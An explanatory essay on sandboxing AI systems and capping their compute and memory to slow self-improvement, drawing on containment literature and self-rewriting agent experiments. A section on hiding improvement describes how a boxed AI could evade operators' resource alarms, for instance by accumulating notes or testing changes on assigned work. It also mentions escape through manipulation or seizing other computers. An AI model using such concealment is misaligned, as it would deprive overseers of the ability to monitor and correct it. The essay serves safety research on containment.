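# Limiting an AI's self-improvement through memory and compute constraints while still allowing rich behaviour

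## What the limits are meant to achieve

Limiting an AI's memory and compute is a proposed way to study it before anyone has reason to trust it. Researchers run the AI in a sandbox (called a "box" in older literature), an isolated computing environment whose connections and resources they set from outside. They limit its processing speed, total computation or memory tightly enough that it cannot quickly make itself more capable, then watch what it does. Self-improvement here means any change an AI makes, to itself or to a successor, that raises what it can do.

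Limits on memory and compute that slow self-improvement may also prevent interesting behaviour, because both need the same abilities. Designing a better AI takes planning, programming and long chains of reasoning, and so does most behaviour that would teach an observer anything. The proposal works only if some range of limits keeps self-improvement slow while still allowing informative behaviour, and nobody can assume in advance that such a range exists.

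### Why anyone would want to limit self-improvement

The worry behind the proposal dates back about sixty years, to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

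In the same pages, Good mentioned in passing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". A sandbox with fixed hardware prevents this. He also guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He offered no derivation, and nobody should use the guess to set a limit. But if it were even roughly right, a dangerous allowance of hardware would be only about twice as large as a harmless one.

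The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster processors make for faster designers of processors. Either could happen without the other, but Chalmers gave an example that combines them. Suppose a machine can produce, in two years of its own working time, a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. Seen from outside, the generations take two years, then one, then half a year, and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Chalmers noted that physical limits rule this out, but the example shows how much of the rapid progress comes from speed.

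If the speed stays fixed and the other numbers are unchanged, each generation takes two years. After four years and two generations, the latest machine is 21% more intelligent than the original, and after twenty years and ten generations it is about 2.6 times as intelligent. Intelligence still grows, but slowly enough that people could follow the process and interrupt it. This calculation assumes that a more intelligent machine needs as much computation to design its successor as a less intelligent one. If it needs less, the intervals shrink again even at constant speed, which is why researchers have built models of an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

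Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew the same division as a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must combine to produce a disaster. An AI can take off because it gets hold of more hardware, develops faster hardware, or writes better software. A hardware cap blocks the first two routes for as long as it holds, but leaves the software route open. Barrett and Baum also note an argument that an AI able to reach more computers than its designers intended could probably reach a great many at once, so takeoff through more hardware is unlikely to be gradual.

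In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how far such an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. He rejected the scenario in which it becomes superintelligent and destroys humanity. That argument addresses the extreme case, but a sandbox operator also has to worry about smaller improvements that would make the existing memory or compute limits inadequate.

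### Boxing, stunting and two other methods

The best-known version of the idea of restricting an AI's resources is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes four ways to control what an AI can do. John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes them with examples.

Boxing restricts what passes between the AI and the world. Physical boxing seals off the hardware, perhaps inside a Faraday cage, since a computer can generate radio waves by moving electrons around in its circuits. Informational boxing limits communication, in the extreme case to a teletype on which the AI may answer only "yes" or "no".

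Incentive methods set up an AI's environment so that it gains more by cooperating than by misbehaving. In Bostrom's example, an AI values secret strings of numbers that its keepers hand out one at a time. The first string gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on, so distant rewards count for almost nothing. If misbehaving always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string, and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, the AI does better to cooperate.

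Bostrom uses the term "stunting" for keeping an AI safe by limiting its faculties, speed, memory or information. For example, developers might run the AI on slow hardware, give it little memory, or give it data only about peptide chemistry. Tripwires are tests that shut the project down if the AI tries to breach its containment, gains abilities too quickly, or shows suspicious changes in its internal processing.

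A limit on compute is a form of stunting, but it depends on keeping the AI boxed, because an AI that can reach other computers can use their compute too. The limit also works well with a tripwire on abilities, because a sudden gain in ability under constant resources is a sign that the AI's software has improved.

Bostrom warns, in Danaher's paraphrase, that an AI stunted too much is just another "dumb" piece of software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicaps. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes the goal as an AI that is useful but cannot recursively improve itself out of its makers' control. It also asks whether it helps or hurts that an AI has many abilities, each at its own level.

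In the favourable case, a system converses, plays, plans and makes revealing mistakes while being poor at AI research, so a wide range of limits is both safe and informative. The unfavourable case is the "self-improvement specialist", an idea from Bostrom that Barrett and Baum include in their list of possible starting points. This is an AI below human level in most respects but with a particular talent for coding and AI research. An observer could watch such a system for a long time, find it dull, and raise the limit. The practical value of the proposal depends largely on which case a given system resembles, and a general impression of how clever the system seems is not enough to tell.

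According to the reading group's notes, boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and someone else's unrestricted AI may overtake a restricted one. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, agree that containment is not a lasting solution, but defend it as a way to test systems while people develop sturdier safety properties. They sort containment measures by their cost to the researcher. Light containment, such as an ordinary software sandbox, is inexpensive and convenient. Medium containment keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment is meant to hold even a superintelligence, but they judge that its cost would make a project in a competitive race fall behind.

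By that standard, a tight compute limit sacrifices a lot of performance. Most security precautions slow a system down as a side effect, which engineers can hope to reduce with better tools, but a compute limit works by slowing the system down. That is probably why later authors, including Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy in their proposal for ceilings on an AI's computing power and memory, have had to argue about how much is enough.

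Chalmers hoped for something related, which he called a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which people would study each generation of AI before allowing it to create the next. He suggested giving early systems a strong aversion to making further systems, but conceded that this was very far from foolproof. Resource limits are meant to achieve the same slow pace without relying on the AI's values. They are still open to his other objection, that a perfectly leakproof box would be pointless, because the box is there so that people can observe the AI, and observing it lets information out.

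### The quantities a limit can apply to

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. A rule written in the wrong unit limits speed instead of total work, or the reverse.

Most current AI systems are neural networks. What a network computes depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts these weights, typically using an enormous number of examples, and inference runs the network without changing them. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word, and usually write one token at a time.

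A compute limit can leave room for a good deal of behaviour and still put training a comparable model from scratch far out of reach. A hypothetical language model with 70 billion weights, all used for every token, needs roughly two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to write one token, or about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. Training takes about three times as much compute per token, so training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A sandbox that lets the finished model write a million tokens, the length of several long books, has to allow about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, which is some four million times less than the training took. Smaller adjustments to existing weights need much less compute, so this comparison doesn't show that the limit would prevent them.

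Memory comes in two main kinds. Working memory holds what the processor is using: the weights and the intermediate results for the current text. Storage, such as a disk, is slower and usually larger, and keeps its contents when the power is off. At two bytes per weight, the imaginary model's weights take up 140 gigabytes of working memory before it processes any text.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between working memory and the processor, often determines how fast a language model runs. A processor's FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to an AI's speed unless one knows what else limits it. To write a single text, the hardware must read all the model's weights once per token. At 10^12 bytes per second, it manages about seven tokens per second, even if the processor, at 10^14 FLOP/s, could do the arithmetic for about seven hundred. Cutting the processor's speed to a tenth would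 not slow the writing. If the model writes many texts side by side, they can share each reading of the weights, and the arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck.

### Rate limits, total budgets and memory caps

A rate limit caps computation per unit of time. A total budget caps all the computation used in a run, however long it lasts. A memory cap limits the data a system can hold, in working memory or in storage. These limits affect the same program differently, though people often refer to all of them as "limiting compute".

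Suppose a program needs 10^18 operations. A machine that performs 10^12 FLOP/s takes a million seconds, or about 12 days, to run it. A rate limit of 10^10 FLOP/s extends this to about three years, but the program still finishes with the same output. A total budget of 10^17 FLOP stops the program a tenth of the way through at any speed, after 28 hours at the full rate or 116 days at the limited rate.

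If the program must also hold 100 gigabytes in memory at once, a 10-gigabyte cap stops it on either machine, however long it is allowed to run. But a programmer or a capable AI can often rewrite a program to need less memory, by processing its data in pieces or recomputing results instead of storing them. This takes extra operations, so a memory cap is harder to get around when the total number of operations is also limited.

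A rate limit also sets a budget for total computation if the machine has a fixed shutdown date. At 10^10 FLOP/s, for example, a machine can perform about 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP in thirty days. Without a shutdown date, a rate limit only gives people more time, which is useful if they use it to monitor the machine. A budget without a rate limit could run out before anyone can react, since a machine capable of 10^17 FLOP/s would use up a budget of 10^17 FLOP in one second.

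These ceilings limit the memory and compute an AI can use, but they don't directly limit what it achieves with them. Suppose an AI has a budget of 10^17 operations and a job that takes 10^18, so it can finish only a tenth of the job. If it finds a method that takes 10^16 operations, it can do the whole job ten times within the same budget. The amount of capability a given amount of compute yields is usually called algorithmic efficiency, and a self-improving AI on fixed hardware would try to raise it.

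### What a speed limit does not slow

*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence, or intellect far beyond the human level, that Bostrom's book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

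A rate limit directly reduces only an AI's speed. If an AI produces thoughts of human quality at a thousand times human pace, cutting its rate a thousandfold makes it comparable to a human colleague. With many copies of an AI, the effect depends on whether the limit applies to each copy or to the whole sandbox. A limit on each copy still permits a thousand copies at human pace, while a limit on the sandbox makes the copies share one allowance. Splitting that allowance can slow the work, because not every task divides well. The reading group gave the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed would find it only a bit sooner than one.

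Quality is harder to limit. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines such a system as one that thinks at least as fast as an ordinary person and far better. A system slowed to a hundredth of human speed would no longer fit the definition, but its answers would be just as good, only later. A cap on total operations or memory can do more, because it rules out answers that need more operations or data than the sandbox allows.

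Bostrom also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. The forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at now, but have the same "indirect reach" because each could create the others. A slow, high-quality system could design a fast one, and the design might fit in a few pages. An operator who limits only speed therefore still has to consider what the AI could design slowly, and what people reading its output might then build.

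## Identifying the ways a sandboxed AI could improve itself

Before choosing limits, an operator needs a list of the changes that the limits should slow down. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) models AI confinement on the safety systems of nuclear power plants and lists five routes to self-improvement: acquiring hardware, learning, rewriting its own code, creating new AIs, and gaining other resources, such as money or human help.

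In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) considered how an AI in a box could still improve itself. They thought it could not upgrade its hardware, would struggle to copy itself, and would also struggle to rewrite its code if the machine stored programs apart from working memory. It could still learn, and it could devise better rules for its own thinking, as the early program Eurisko did. They guessed that these two routes might raise its intelligence 10 to 1,000 times, perhaps enough to get out of the box. No measurement supports that range, and the paper calls its figures "guestimates".

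### From the list to present systems

Both papers describe an AI as a program that reads and edits its own source code. A language model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, which neither people nor the model can usefully edit by hand. A much smaller, ordinary program, which researchers call a scaffold or harness, controls what text the model receives, which tools it can use and when it stops. The model and its scaffold together make up an agent.

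Turchin's categories therefore divide differently today. Learning can mean retraining the weights or adding to persistent memory, which is the notes, code or data that an AI keeps from one task to the next. Rewriting its own code can mean changing the scaffold or speeding up the software that runs the model. Creating a new AI usually means training a successor. An AI can also use more test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, which Turchin doesn't list separately. It might reason for longer, or try a task five times and keep the best attempt. The two remaining categories, hardware and other resources, lie outside the sandbox, so limiting them depends on the sandbox's isolation.

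| Route | What it mostly consumes | Write access it needs | Limits that affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a successor from scratch | Enormous computation; working memory for a second model; storage for training data | Somewhere to save and run new weights | Total budget, memory cap |
| Retraining existing weights | Moderate computation; more working memory than inference | The weights, or a file of adjustments to them | Memory cap, read-only weights, a tight total budget |
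| Rewriting the scaffold | Little computation to write, much more to test; very little storage | The scaffold's code | Read-only code; a total budget, through the cost of testing |
| Accumulating notes and tools | Little computation; very little storage | Persistent memory | A very small storage cap, or erasing notes between tasks |
| Making its software faster | Computation for trial runs, which later savings can repay | The code that runs the model | Read-only code |
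| Spending more test-time compute | Computation; working memory that grows with the length of the text | None | Total budget, or a ceiling for each task |

A rate limit delays every route in the table but closes none of them. Faster software is a particular problem because each speed-up lets the AI do more within the same compute limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* indicates how large this effect could be. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

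The starting code presumably left a lot of room for improvement, and we shouldn't expect a factor of 52 from software that engineers have already tuned. But if an AI found an improvement that large in its own sandbox, it could do 52 times as much with the same budget.

### Agents that rewrote their own programs

An agent can improve a good deal while its weights stay the same. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, their system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Another model read the logs of that agent's failures and proposed one improvement, which the agent then wrote into its own code. The new version tried ten programming tasks, went on to a longer test if it did well enough, and joined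 the archive if it could still edit code.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes were simple, such as letting the editing tool view a range of lines or replace a single string, when the original could only show or overwrite whole files. Other versions of the agent made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

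The improvements also worked with a model that had not helped find them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of tasks in the first scaffold and 59.5% in the best evolved one. An operator who replaces the model in a sandbox but keeps the old scaffold may therefore pass the previous model's gains on to the new one.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a similar system called SICA, which also left the model's weights unchanged. In SICA, the best agent so far always makes the next change. Test scores count for half of an agent's ranking, and low cost and speed count for a quarter each. Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. It hardly improved on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model inside the agent already answered many of those questions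 well, and the researchers suspect that the added reasoning steps sometimes interrupted the model's own. A better scaffold seems to help most when the model has the ability for a task but lacks convenient tools.

These experiments used little compute compared with training. SICA used about 250,000 tokens per task, including text it read, and tested each version on at least 100 tasks. Sixteen versions, counting the original, would need at least 400 million tokens. For the imaginary model with 70 billion weights from the previous section, that comes to about 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to train it from scratch, but 400 times the sandbox budget that let the model write a million tokens. That sandbox budget would cover only four of SICA's test tasks, so a sandbox could permit several books' worth of output and still rule out a repeat of this experiment.

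In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the procedure for deciding what to improve, and the agent could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. After 80 iterations, its agent had gone from 8.4% to 26.7% on the Polyglot coding benchmark, roughly the same gain as its predecessor. More interestingly, agents that had developed by predicting whether research papers would be accepted and designing rewards for simulated robots were also better at producing agents to grade olympiad mathematics. They had invented persistent memory and a way to track their own performance. The researchers say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and every version depended on models whose weights stayed fixed.

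Scores have continued to rise. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues with an agent that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. Final scores alone don't separate the effect of self-improvement from that of a better starting model. The agent used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, as its name indicates, has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It therefore needs about 6 × 10^9 operations per token, about 23 times fewer than the imaginary model. A compute limit based on a larger model's needs could leave this agent with plenty of room to improve itself.

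An agent can raise its score by keeping notes or making tools, without a long search through versions of its scaffold. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) includes MemCoder, which refines a memory of past code changes and went from 68.4% to 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Live-SWE-agent, which makes new tools while it works, went from 70.6% to 75.4%. These gains are smaller than those of the 2025 agents, but MemCoder and Live-SWE-agent started from much higher scores.

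### A model that changed its weights

SEAL, the system that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) described in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, alters its weights. The model reads a passage and writes out statements that follow from it. A training program then uses those statements to adjust a small set of added weights, and the adjusted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop rewards the model for writing statements that lead to better answers, so it learns to produce better training material for itself.

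The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions before any adjustment. Training on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%. Training on the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from statements that the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote. In a second experiment, a model with about one billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

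Testing one set of statements took 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five attempts per passage, require 500 tests, which take about four to six hours if run one after another. That is far closer to a sandbox's budget than training a successor would be. People still had to supply SEAL with the passages, the questions and answers, and the training program. The model's performance on earlier passages also declined as it learned new ones.

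In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) propose alternating between changes to the scaffold and changes to the model's weights. Researchers improve the scaffold, train the model on records of its work, and then rebuild the scaffold for the new model. Of the 65 scaffolds they compared, the best solved 4.0% more tasks than an existing scaffold, and records from a further set of runs supplied 438 training examples. Even if a sandbox forbids weight changes, someone could therefore later train a successor on its logs.

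### How much of the gain is extra computation

Some apparent self-improvement comes from spending more test-time compute. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared automatic scaffold rewriting with making several attempts at each task, on similar budgets. It tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computer-terminal tasks. A single attempt with the original scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks on average. Making five independent attempts and having the model choose among them solved 72.3%, while rewriting the scaffold solved 67.4%. When the methods could check their work against the tests, repeated attempts solved 82.0% and rewriting solved 69.7%.

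Long games were an exception. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires players to work out unfamiliar rules, adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated refinement by 80%. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that extra test-time compute, or overfitting to the benchmark, explained much of the gains in many settings.

This is mostly good news for an operator, since a total budget directly limits repeated attempts. But repeated attempts probably don't explain SICA's gains, because SICA used about as many tokens per task at the end as at the start. Overfitting is a more serious worry for SICA, which chose its best versions using the same tasks on which it reported its score. The Darwin Gödel Machine has better evidence against overfitting. An agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

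### Whether a boxed AI could hide its improvement

Turchin argues that a boxed AI trying to improve itself against its operator's wishes faces a conflict between improving effectively and keeping the operator from noticing. The most effective methods involve building a copy, running it in a test environment and restarting the system, all of which change how the machine uses its resources. He writes that just making a model of itself would more than double an AI's computation. An operator can make it harder to improve unnoticed by leaving little spare capacity and setting alarms on memory and energy use.

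Turchin and Denkenberger explain that the copy is necessary because a program that alters the lines it is executing may crash. The program therefore has to edit a second version and then either restart or run both. It also has to find out whether the new version is better.

The argument is sound for a successor with its own weights. A second copy of the imaginary model needs another 140 gigabytes of working memory, so it cannot load beside the original on a machine with 160 gigabytes, even if the operator doesn't notice the attempt.

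The argument is much weaker for a new scaffold or a set of notes. A copy of the scaffold is a few text files, and both versions can take turns using the same weights. The improvement may also barely change resource use. SICA's original agent used an average of $1.91, 130 seconds and 240,000 tokens per task. The fourteenth revision used $2.20, 117 seconds and 250,000 tokens, and solved about three times as many SWE-bench tasks. An observer who watched only the resources used per task would have seen almost no sign of this improvement. This is partly because SICA's scoring rewarded low cost and speed, but an AI that wanted to avoid attention would also have an incentive to keep its resource use low.

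Testing is harder to conceal because it is expensive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Testing 80 agents this way would have cost about $28,000, more than the whole run, so weak agents were tested on only ten tasks.

Small improvements need even more testing, because chance easily hides them. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a chess program that is 1% better than its predecessor, and say that confirming this takes more than 10,000 games, about a day on a home computer. But 10,000 games are too few, because a result of 5,050 wins to 4,950 is only one standard deviation from an even score. If the two programs were equally strong, the new one would still do at least that well about one time in six. At the same win rate, reaching two standard deviations takes about 40,000 games, ignoring draws.

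The same arithmetic applies to coding agents. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Detecting a two-point improvement with similar confidence would take about 5,000 tasks per version, if the two versions attempt different tasks. At SICA's rate of roughly $2 per task, that would cost $10,000 per version, more than SICA's entire run. An AI that makes many small changes without such tests will keep some harmful ones. SICA's process was open and fairly thorough, yet one revision scored 27% after its predecessor had scored 44%.

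An AI could limit the compute it uses for testing in three ways. First, it can make changes that only speed up its software, which are easy to check by running the new version, timing it and comparing its output with the old one's. Second, it can adopt better rules for thinking, which Turchin and Denkenberger concede need less testing than new code. Third, it can test a change on the work it already has to do. If its operator assigns a hundred programming tasks, for example, it can write a note after each one and see whether the note helps with the next. These tests will look exactly like the behaviour the operator wants to observe. This method is slow because the AI cannot choose its tests or repeat them at will, but it uses almost no extra compute.

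Methods are also becoming more efficient. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for example, describes a way for agents to diagnose their weaknesses better without extra test tasks. Researchers told every system in these experiments to improve and recorded what it did, so the experiments didn't test concealment, but they did measure the resources involved. Those figures suggest that alarms on compute and memory would reveal a new model, would probably reveal a systematic search for a better scaffold, and could easily miss an accumulation of useful notes. An operator has to read or erase the notes to guard against that.

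### What counts as rapid

AI companies have had to define rapid self-improvement for their safety frameworks, where they specify which AI abilities call for stronger precautions. The definitions differ in what they measure, and companies revise them from one version of a framework to the next.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets its highest threshold at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. At that speed, a new generation of model would take a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, for instance four weeks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) sets its threshold at two years of AI progress in one year, based on the average pace between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional hardware, and estimates the doubled pace at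 roughly a thousandfold increase in a year. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) refers to progress substantially faster than historical rates but gives no multiple.

These thresholds are too coarse for a sandbox because they describe the progress of a whole company or field, with thousands of people and large data centres. The Darwin Gödel Machine multiplied its score by two and a half in two weeks without coming near any of them, because its underlying model never changed. Yet an operator who had set limits for its first agent would have had to reconsider them for its last.

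A more useful definition for a sandbox is that self-improvement is rapid if, between two reviews by the operator, the AI can gain enough ability to make the last assessment of its limits unreliable. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours on average, so an operator who reviewed it weekly would have found about 40 new agents each time.

The number of versions between reviews is roughly *rT*/*c*, where *r* is the permitted rate of computation, *T* is the time between reviews and *c* is the computation needed to make and test one version. SICA's tests can serve as a guide to *c*. Running a hundred tasks at 250,000 tokens each would take the imaginary model about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP. At 10^14 FLOP/s, the tests for one version take about ten hours, which allows about 17 versions a week. At 10^12 FLOP/s, the tests take about 40 days, but the model can still write seven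 tokens per second, which is fast enough for a conversation.

That gap is encouraging, but the operator controls only *r* and *T*. An AI that tests each version on ten tasks instead of a hundred cuts the 40 days to four, and a useful note may not need a separate test.

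## Choosing how much computing power and memory to allow

Suggested memory figures for a restricted AI range from 64 kilobytes, as in a 1982 home computer, to 125 terabytes, a high estimate for the human brain. The largest is about two billion times the smallest. The figures differ partly because their aims differ, since a limit on every computer in the world has to do more than a limit on one sandbox, and partly because people know little about the minimum hardware a dangerous AI would need.

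### The human brain as a yardstick

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, should have no more computing resources than a person. They estimate that the brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with some five thousand synapses, or connections. At one bit per synapse, it stores at most about 10^15 bits. For processing speed, they use an upper estimate of 10^17 operations per second from an early paper by Bostrom.

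They recommend far less storage than these outer bounds. Their suggestion of "about 10Mb" goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. They call more than 10 gigabytes unsafe.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy mix up bits and bytes, which differ by a factor of eight, so the units should be checked before using these numbers. They price a brain's worth of storage at about $50,000, at the 2017 rate of $0.05 per gigabyte, but that is the price of 10^15 bytes. They had derived 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, which would have cost about $6,250. Similarly, Turing's figure was 10^7 binary digits, or 1.25 megabytes, so an operator who reads the recommendation as 10 megabytes allows eight times as much.

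A bigger problem with the appeal to Turing is that the 10^7 digits in the passage Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote is the amount of storage he thought engineers of the time could practicably build. He thought a machine might need up to 10^9 digits, or 125 megabytes, to play the imitation game well. Success in a short conversation also doesn't show general intelligence. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves describe A.L.I.C.E., a program that won an annual Turing test contest three times with a long list of canned answers and no ability to reason.

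The 10-gigabyte limit is based on the size of Wikipedia, whose compressed English text took up about 12 gigabytes. The argument is that an AI with permanent access to that text would be qualitatively superintelligent. But having access to an encyclopedia is very different from being able to use what is in it. A person can keep a copy of Wikipedia on a phone without gaining that ability.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that, even under the speed limit, an AI that thinks no faster than a human could still think better. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and its algorithms may not be the best possible, so an AI could do more than a person with the same number of operations. They therefore want to restrict the AI's software too, and they admit that a machine under such heavy constraints might not show general intelligence at all.

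The brain's estimated maximum of 10^17 operations per second is also a very loose limit for a sandbox. In the previous section, the imaginary model with 70 billion weights used about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP to test one new version of a self-improving coding agent. A sandbox running at the brain's estimated maximum could finish that test in about 35 seconds.

### Computers too small for a dangerous AI

Another approach is to limit hardware so much that no dangerous AI could run on it. Cogliati (2025), in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, proposes such limits for computers in general, and considers a cap of 64 KiB on total storage definitely enough to prevent an AI from gaining independence and a cap of 2 MiB very likely enough. Under this proposal, an ordinary computer could have 10 million FLOP/s, 512 KiB of working memory and two small floppy disks, with the memory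 and disks totalling just under 2 MiB. People who accepted a licence that ruled out AI work could have 1 GiB of memory and a billion FLOP/s.

The argument for such low limits is that they could leave an AI too little memory for the abilities it would need to escape. Manipulating people takes fluent language, and manipulating the physical world takes some ability to simulate it. An AI might also escape by taking over other computers, which a sandbox has to prevent by isolation. The Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, has 65,536 bytes of memory. Without compression, that is too little for a bare list of 10,000 English words, which takes about 76,000 bytes, and an adult knows perhaps 20,000 words. It is also too little to simulate a cube of particles, ten along each side, which takes 72,000 bytes if the simulation stores nine four-byte numbers per particle for the starting state and nine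 more for the end.

A machine with 512 KiB of memory is only slightly less limited. Language programs commonly represent each word as a list of a hundred or more numbers, and at one byte per number, about 5,000 words would fill the memory.

For larger machines, the argument has to rely on judgement. A Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer with 8 MiB of memory and 160 million FLOP/s, is probably safe, because people have had machines like it for about half a century without creating AGI by accident. A Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobbyist's computer with 4 GiB and 13.5 billion FLOP/s, could be safe or dangerous. IBM's Watson, which had 16 TiB and 80 trillion FLOP/s in 2011, is probably dangerous given present AI techniques, and one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers almost certainly is. Such a supercomputer is 2.4 trillion times as fast as the machine that is almost certainly safe.

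The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that human programmers have not found a way to build AGI on a Cray-1. An AI looking for more efficient software might do better.

### How a small language model compares

Today's language models provide a useful check on both proposals, neither of which started from them. Developers often store a model's weights at four bits each, with some loss of quality, so a gigabyte holds about two billion weights. At four bits, Qwen2.5-7B, the model used in the SEAL experiments, takes up about 4 gigabytes. This open-weight model, which anyone can download, converses fluently and writes simple programs. In SEAL, it also learned to write better training material for itself, although people supplied the training program and the process needed more memory than running the model does.

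A sandbox under Trazzi and Yampolskiy's 10-gigabyte limit could therefore hold a model whose behaviour is worth observing and that can take part in its own improvement. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 78.3% on a set of real programming problems with a self-improved scaffold, needs about 17.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so the limit would exclude it unless someone compressed it further. In this case the limit happens to separate a model that is weaker at programming from a much stronger one, but Trazzi and Yampolskiy chose it for a reason unrelated to programming.

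The suggested 10-megabyte limit, by contrast, would probably be safe but would leave little behaviour to observe. It allows about 20 million weights at four bits each. Even the small model that chose its own training settings for visual puzzles has a billion weights and would need fifty times as much memory, so the limit would exclude every language model in the self-improvement experiments of the previous section.

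Cogliati's limits are lower still. If a computer is too small for fluent language, that is a good reason to think it can't persuade someone to release it, but small language models show that being large enough does not establish whether it can. A Raspberry Pi 4B can run a model with a billion weights and has enough processing power for nearly seven tokens per second. It can hold a conversation, and no one has observed one starting an intelligence explosion. An operator who wants rich behaviour has to allow gigabytes, at least a thousand times the highest limit that this reasoning supports.

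### Human-level AI on a home computer

Small models are poor evidence of how capable an AI could eventually be with gigabytes of memory, because their software may be far from the best possible. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, tried to estimate how much hardware AGI would need once its software was good. The estimate was for an AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after it became widely known how to build one. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming computer from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run such an AI at human speed.

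To estimate speed, Byrnes started from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who put the brain's activity at 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses per second. Byrnes thought the top of that range was too high and cut it to 10^14. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, and Byrnes chose 1. The result, 10^14 FLOP/s, is close to what the graphics card can do and a thousandth of the figure that Trazzi and Yampolskiy used.

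Byrnes thinks even this is generous, because an AI could use the brain's methods without imitating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them.

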